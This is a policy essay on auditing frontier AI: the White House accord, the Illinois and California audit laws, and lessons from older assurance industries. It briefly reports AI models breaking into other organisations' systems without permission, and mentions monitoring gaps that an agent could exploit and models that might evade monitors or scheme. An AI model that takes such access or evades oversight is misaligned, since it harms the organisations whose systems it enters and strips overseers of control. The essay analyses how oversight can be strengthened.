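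1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

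The accord's wording on hacking follows several recent incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote only that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

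Even a diligent auditor would check only whether the controls operate "as intended". If a developer decides that its monitoring software should review 5% of what its AI agents do, an auditor who confirms that it does can report that the control works, although an agent could do a lot of damage in the other 95%.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies only "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline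 for external auditor*. No deadline applies to the audit itself, so a company could meet every date and still not receive its auditor's report until 2028.

The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies will hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will presumably test against. It would be easy for a company to ask its auditor to help write those standards, but the auditor would then be judging its own work.

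Desai objects that the accord doesn't define a qualified or independent auditor, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A company could also agree a narrow scope with its auditor, and customers might take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such audits and would gain customers from a rule that favoured accredited firms. But New York's experience supports her. The city barred auditors with financial ties to their clients, and many of the audits were still poor.

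Desai also argues that the work needs two kinds of expertise. A technical evaluator such as METR knows how a model might evade a monitor, while an accounting firm knows how to check that the monitor was on all year. Because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", a company can hire whichever is less likely to find its weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps count the assessors they already admit toward the accord, although each of OpenAI's four assessors examines only part of the company's controls.

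### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first American law to require yearly independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. The bill had support from both parties, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

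The Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely follow California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law counts a company as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only a few companies meet both conditions.

Each of these companies must publish a framework, updated every year, that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit covers the developer's compliance and its internal controls. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large developer.

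Illinois gives more detail than the White House on auditor independence. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) explains that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, that its pay must not depend on the audit's result, and that the developer must give it the materials it needs. The official summary does not mention a register or licence for auditors.

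According to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive them. It lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum first fine is more than the estimated cost of an audit at AAL-1, the lowest of the proposed assurance levels, so a company has a financial reason to buy that audit if it expects the state to notice a violation, but less reason to pay for a deeper one.

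Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a step from disclosure to independent verification. This is fair, but much of the audit checks whether the developer followed rules it wrote itself. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to asking each new model 20 times for help with a biological weapon. The auditor can confirm that staff did this and that the model refused every time. But a model that gives dangerous help in 5% of attempts would still pass about 36% of the time. The auditor might criticise the test as too small, but the developer would have followed its framework.

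The Illinois law's one big advantage over the EU's is that it can begin on time, though with weaker criteria. Its auditors can start with the developer's own framework, whereas European providers are still waiting for technical standards.

Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the Illinois measure also reserves AI regulation to the state, so cities such as Chicago may be unable to copy New York City's law on hiring tools.

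### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that set rules for AI auditors but don't require any company to hire one.

From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor has to show its registration number in advertisements, give the client a report with a signed statement that the audit followed the law, and turn down work where a financial or personal tie would impair its independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. AI auditors who aren't accountants will therefore risk losing their registration if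 they do careless work, whereas few of them risk a comparable penalty now.

Legislators weakened one of the independence rules. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so they could apparently start negotiating as soon as it ends.

Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules. If the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. The exemption spares accountants from following two similar sets of rules, but the board's investigators may know little about the AI work they will have to judge.

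The register may also be expensive for a small profession. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. Fewer than 100 may register, since only 11 auditors produced all the published audits that researchers found in New York.

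Registration doesn't seem to require proof of competence. SB 813 is meant to provide that proof (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It requires the same agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating some auditors as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the client's control. It must also have procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over a misleading audit report or poor cybersecurity.

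An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but the IVO still has a reason to please the company because it will want to be hired again.

Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could test the same model differently and reach different conclusions. To help identify standards, the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. As in Britain's consortium, companies under assessment will help decide how assessors work.

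CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the first version of the bill would have let private bodies certify AI systems. If a certified system injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. For example, a patient suing over a dangerous answer from a hospital's certified chatbot would have had to overcome the presumption created by a certificate the developer had paid for. Under the final law, the court can consider an audit that followed one of the identified standards, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

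A later version, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, would have set up a commission to write two sets of standards, one to test whether AI systems met California's legal requirements and the other to test whether they went substantially further. The final law includes neither the commission nor these standards. Under it, the state mainly judges the assessors and leaves much of the judgement about AI to them.

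### How the state laws compare

Virginia has only ordered a study. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license independent AI auditors. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised on the Illinois and California bills, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

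| Law | Who is covered | What the auditor checks | What is published | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance and internal controls | A summary and a redacted report | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want to become IVOs | Risks of an AI system, by methods the auditor proposes | The criteria for IVOs | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
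| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells covered AI audits | Controls needed to comply with state law | Information about each registered auditor | 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | No one yet | Nothing yet | Recommendations to legislators | Possible bill in early 2027 |

Throughout 2028, Illinois will require developers to have an audit, while California will have no register of auditors who might do it. California will have criteria for IVOs by then if the agency meets its deadline. Illinois could adopt those criteria, but no rule requires auditors there to meet them.

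SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses controls "necessary for compliance with state law". If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, an audit that a company buys only to keep its promise to the White House may fall outside the register. But California already requires large frontier developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the same controls will often serve both purposes, and a careful auditor would probably register anyway.

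The accord can't override any of these laws because it has no legal force, but Congress could by passing a statute. The White House (2026) has proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had not enacted by July. Representative Lori Trahan and others introduced a bipartisan bill that month (MLex, 2026).

If Congress stopped states from regulating the development of AI, Illinois's audit requirement would be the most vulnerable, because it applies directly to developers. California's register might survive, because states have long licensed professions, but it could apply to few audits. It covers only audits that check controls required by state law, and Congress would have removed many of those requirements. Virginia has no rules yet for Congress to override, though a broad federal law could make its study pointless.

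No state will require a frontier audit until 2028, so the number of audits in 2027 will depend mostly on the accord and on customers. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", according to MLex, and she may well be right about legislation.

### Who should oversee the auditors

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important ways AI creates risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

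The new rules meet these conditions only in part. The Illinois law covers risks from models that developers use internally, which many earlier tests missed. But both that law and the accord focus on catastrophic or security risks, so neither would help an applicant whom the hospital's hiring software had ranked unfairly. The first draft of SB 813 came close to shielding AI companies from liability, and the final version is much better in that respect.

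The order of the rules also matters. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a federal plan from OpenAI that included third-party audits. It argued that the plan's obligations, though presented as a list, have to be met in sequence, and that nobody had stated the prerequisites. The same criticism applies to much of what politicians did later that year. An audit needs a competent auditor, who needs a valid test, which needs some agreement about the risk. A duty with a distant start date can push people to supply these things, as may happen in Illinois, but the accord gave companies only three months to find an auditor.

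One proposal is to copy the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the firms that audit American listed companies. It registers those firms, inspects samples of their audits and can fine them or bar them from the work. A similar body for AI auditors could ask for an auditor's working papers to check whether the auditor had tested anything. It would have had a good chance of catching the New York auditors who gave applicants random scores.

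The board's inspectors would need standards to judge audits against, however, and these barely exist for frontier AI. If six developers each bought one audit a year, the board would have only six audits to inspect, but it would still need experts who understood all of them and worked for neither the developers nor their auditors. The developers would still choose and pay their auditors, so the auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, even if the board could punish them for it.

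The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and use the money to support the auditors. It would also act as a neutral intermediary in assigning auditors to companies. Auditors could then criticise a developer without worrying about losing its business, because their next job would come through the clearinghouse. Tech Policy Press makes a similar case for pooled funding.

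The federation's argument starts from the premise that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, because METR has assessed DeepSeek and Qwen models without partnering with their developers, and government institutes also test models. But it fairly describes how most assessors gain access to leading American developers.

The plan's weak point is that joining is optional. A developer can stay out if it expects an embarrassing report, or leave after receiving one. If five developers each paid $2 million a year and one left, the clearinghouse would lose a fifth of its income and the client it most needed to examine. Compulsory fees would solve this, but Congress would have to impose them.

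Political influence is a further risk. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It therefore proposes that private auditors do the technical work and the government oversee them. This would keep officials out of the details of each test, but whoever ran the clearinghouse could still assign a friendly auditor to a favoured company or a hostile one to its rival.

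Private standards need no new agency or licence. AIUC-1 is already in use, and AIUC can update it much faster than a legislature could change a law. But no public body could stop AIUC from issuing certificates if its tests became too easy. AIUC-1 covers agents that companies sell, not how a frontier developer trains its models or uses them internally.

California's SB 813 leaves room to combine private standards with public oversight. It tells the agency to consider existing standards and, where practicable, to accept audits prepared for other purposes if they satisfy its requirements. A developer could then use one audit for the state, its customers and perhaps the accord, avoiding much repeated work. The state's approval would also be very valuable to whoever owned the standard, so companies that sell standards are likely to try to influence the working groups.

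## How older assurance industries matured

AI assurance took seven years to go from the first public warnings, in 2016, to a legally required audit, in 2023. Electrical testing and company audit each took about a century to make the same progress. AI assurers may have moved faster because they learned from these older industries, or because they skipped some of the work.

### Three histories

In the early 1880s, electric lights started fires in American mills, and the insurers who paid for the damage wrote local rules for wiring. In 1893 they sent an inspector, William Merrill, to check the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year, with insurers' money, he opened the small laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). A national wiring code followed in 1897. UL had been selling tests for nine years when it published its first product standard, for a fire door, in 1903. In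 the early 1970s, American workplace rules began to require laboratory approval for some electrical equipment, and they named UL and one competitor as acceptable laboratories. The government did not create a procedure for judging whether a laboratory was competent until 1988.

Company audit grew out of financial scandals. In 1721 Charles Snell, a London writing master and accountant, examined the books of a firm involved in the South Sea Bubble. British law required companies to appoint auditors from 1844, though the auditors could be untrained shareholders. Parliament dropped the rule for most companies in 1856. American accountants got their first official guide to auditing a balance sheet in 1917, and in 1933 Congress made audits compulsory for companies selling new shares to the public.

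Five years later, investigators found that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had invented roughly $20 million of inventory and customer debts. Its auditors had checked the paperwork without visiting the warehouses, which was normal at the time. The profession then told auditors to inspect inventory in person.

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that some people now want to copy for AI. Until then, the main routine check on American audits was review by other accountants.

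Information security developed faster. In 1970 a Pentagon task force warned that computers shared by many users could not reliably keep secrets apart. In 1983 the Pentagon published criteria for secure systems, known as the Orange Book, and government staff evaluated systems against them. In 1991 Britain began licensing commercial laboratories to do similar evaluations. The Common Criteria merged the American, Canadian and European rules in 1996. From 2002, American agencies had to buy evaluated security products for national-security systems.

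SOC 2 grew out of a standard that accountants adopted in 1992 for examining companies that process other companies' financial data. Customers began treating the resulting reports as proof of good security, which the standard had never covered, so the AICPA introduced SOC 2 in 2011 to meet the demand for proof of security. No general law requires it. Accountants already had licences and peer review, so SOC 2 had oversight from the start, but this did not prevent the copied reports that the AICPA warned about in 2026.

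| Milestone | Electrical products | Company accounts | Information security | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harm or alarm | Early 1880s, fires from electric lights | 1720, South Sea Bubble | 1970, Pentagon task force | 2016, *Machine Bias* and O'Neil's book |
| First standard | 1897, national wiring code | 1917, American guide to audits | 1983, Orange Book | 2023, ISO/IEC 42001 |
| First paid assessor | 1894, Merrill's laboratory | 1721, Snell | 1991, British commercial laboratories | By 2021, voluntary audits of hiring software |
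| First legal duty | Early 1970s, American workplace rules | 1844, British company law | 2002, American purchasing rule | 2023, New York City's audit law |
| First oversight of assessors | 1988, federal recognition of laboratories | 2002, PCAOB | 1991, British licences | 2025, first UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 |

The dates depend on which events one counts. Many American cities had made the wiring code legally binding long before the 1970s, and the column on company accounts mixes British and American events. In the United States, 69 years passed between the 1933 law and the creation of the PCAOB.

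The time from first alarm to first oversight of the assessors still differs widely between industries: about nine years in AI, 21 in information security, more than a century in electrical testing and 282 years in company audit. The AI figure makes oversight look quicker than it was, because it ends with UKAS's accreditation, which covers only firms that certify management systems. The period would be 13 years if measured to 2029, when California's broader register of AI auditors is due.

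Information security is probably the fairest comparison for AI assurance, because both started with existing institutions, whereas Merrill had nothing similar to build on. Britain was already accrediting other kinds of laboratory when it began to license security laboratories, and UKAS was already accrediting other certifiers when ISO/IEC 42001 appeared.

### The certified breast implants

Even an established system can certify a dangerous product. In March 2010, French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had filled many of its breast implants with an unapproved silicone gel. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. The company held European certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, the kind of outside assessor that the EU AI Act relies on for medical devices.

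Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* explains that the law at the time required a notified body to inspect the manufacturer's quality system, examine the design documents, and return to check that the manufacturer still followed the system. TÜV did all three. A 2023 ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, records that TÜV approved the quality system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times. The first renewal came in October 2002, the month when, according to criminal investigators, PIP started using the unapproved gel.

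TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all by appointment. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that it never physically inspected the implants or audited PIP's business records. TÜV Rheinland defends this in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), saying its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, "not to test the final products".

A simple comparison of PIP's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it made might have exposed the fraud. According to the Cour de cassation, PIP bought none of the gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, and they told investigators that verifying supplies of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit, but they evidently didn't make this comparison. TÜV argued that it would have been complicated, because PIP bought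 many materials for many products and kept stocks. That would excuse missing a small shortfall, but it is a weak excuse for missing a year without any purchases.

Accounts of PIP's books differ somewhat. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP falsified invoices to make it look as if it had bought the expected amount of medical gel. If so, the comparison might have revealed nothing unusual. The French courts' account is probably more reliable, because they relied on the criminal investigation, which found a visible drop in purchases.

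People also disagree about whether surprise visits would have helped. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) concludes that they would necessarily have revealed how PIP hid its own gel during the yearly audits. In its *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company*, the French health products agency, AFSSAPS, saw no obvious reason to think that even an unexpected inspection would have worked against such an elaborate fraud. The agency had not itself inspected PIP between 2001 and 2010, so it had some interest in believing this. It also recommended more surprise inspections, with raw materials checked against finished products every time.

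The fraud was discovered because implants ruptured. Surgeons reported more ruptures in 2008 and 2009, one surgeon wrote to the agency repeatedly, and somebody tipped off the agency. Until 2009, PIP's reported rupture rate was similar to its competitors'.

The courts have spent years deciding how much of this was TÜV's fault. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. In 2021 the court in Aix held TÜV liable and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, or about €40 million in total. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also held TÜV liable, but only for a limited period.

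In May 2023 the Cour de cassation agreed that the missing gel was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. But it partly overturned the Aix ruling, which had blamed TÜV for certifying implants from April 2001, before the fraud began. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported the day's decisions as final confirmation of TÜV's liability, while TÜV emphasised that the court had quashed all or part of the earlier judgments. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, cites another French ruling, from 2024, that the certifier could be liable. The criminal courts, however, treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud.

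An AI vendor could commit much the same fraud more easily by letting an assessor examine ranking software that runs on an expensive model, then switching its customers to a cheap one. An assessor could look for this by comparing the vendor's bills with its sales. If the vendor paid for 20,000 requests to the approved model in a year when its software ranked a million applicants, something else must have ranked most of them. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that the European Commission had responded to the scandal by requiring assessors of medical devices to do more of this kind of checking, through random, unannounced factory audits and checks for substituted materials.

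### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

PIP chose its own certifier, and American companies still choose and pay their own auditors, even after Enron. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a more radical change.

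Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with high potential for pollution have had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. Strict rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile factory, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

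The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

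| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Audits that put airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements that put them there | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

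Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this well, because the dirtiest plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

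The experiment tested the changes together, so the researchers couldn't measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests they helped, but the bonuses weren't assigned separately. The researchers also warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. The non-profit 3ie, which funded the study, attributes this partly to local conditions. A court had imposed the original audits, the regulator had helped design the experiment, and even the industries and auditors agreed that the old system didn't work.

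### What would carry over to AI

Random assignment and fixed fees could work for New York's hiring audits. An employer could no longer drop an auditor who found a low impact ratio, and the fee would be enough to cover the work. A second auditor could also easily check a report by recalculating the impact ratios from the same records. If each report had a one in five chance of being checked, an auditor who invented scores for 15 employers would have about a 96% chance of having at least one report checked.

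Frontier developers are a harder case because only a handful of groups can investigate whether a model schemes against its developer, and those groups don't all have the same skills. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and any of them could take a water sample. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and these would suit frontier developers better than a new auditor every year.

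The Gujarat method also needs a measurement that two people can repeat. The legal limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and the colleges used the same equipment at the same point in the plant. Two teams testing an AI model for deception may use different tests and disagree in good faith. A bonus for accuracy could do harm here, because it would reward auditors for matching the results of whichever test the funder had chosen, including a bad one.

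Finally, the plants had reason to fear the regulator, which had cut off utilities at about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. Honest auditors in New York would have given applicants better information, but employers would have had less reason to change their software because New York doesn't penalise a bad ratio.

### Whether speed is a bad sign

The speed of AI assurance's growth may mean that products arrived before valid tests, as chatbot filters and New York's bias audits did, so certificates may mislead people. A certificate can also displace other checks, as the PIP case shows. After inspecting PIP in 2001, AFSSAPS scheduled no more inspections for years, partly because it was satisfied with PIP's answers and partly because TÜV was doing the regular checks. Similarly, a hospital may decide not to test its ranking software because the software has a certificate.

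The more favourable reading is that standards have often followed practice, and that AI assurance borrows mature methods. Merrill's laboratory tested products before it published standards for them, and accountants audited companies for almost two centuries before the American guide of 1917. Brundage and colleagues want the AI industry to quickly adopt best practices from mature industries, and some of this has happened. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers work under rules that already existed for other management systems.

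Both readings are partly right, because procedures are much easier to borrow than tests. An auditor can check who approved an AI model the same way they check who approved a payment, but accounting methods don't help determine whether a model is biased or how often a filter fails. The favourable reading therefore fits management-system certificates fairly well, while the unfavourable one fits bias audits and filters better.

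Two features of AI make early mistakes harder to correct. The first is that AI systems change within weeks. UL could test a lamp and then visit the factory to see whether the company still made it the same way. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one fails. This would help only if the auditor hears about the change.

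People also dispute what to measure in AI. Merrill's insurers all wanted fewer fires and could count them. In the dispute over *Machine Bias*, each side had figures to support its own definition of fairness. More experience with audits won't settle that kind of disagreement, so AI assurance may not mature as the older industries did, even given as much time.

The time it takes to discover bad assurance probably matters more than the time it takes to start selling assurance. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, and TÜV did not send its yearly reports to the French agency. Researchers found the faults in New York's audits within about two years of the first enforcement, because the law made employers publish the audits.
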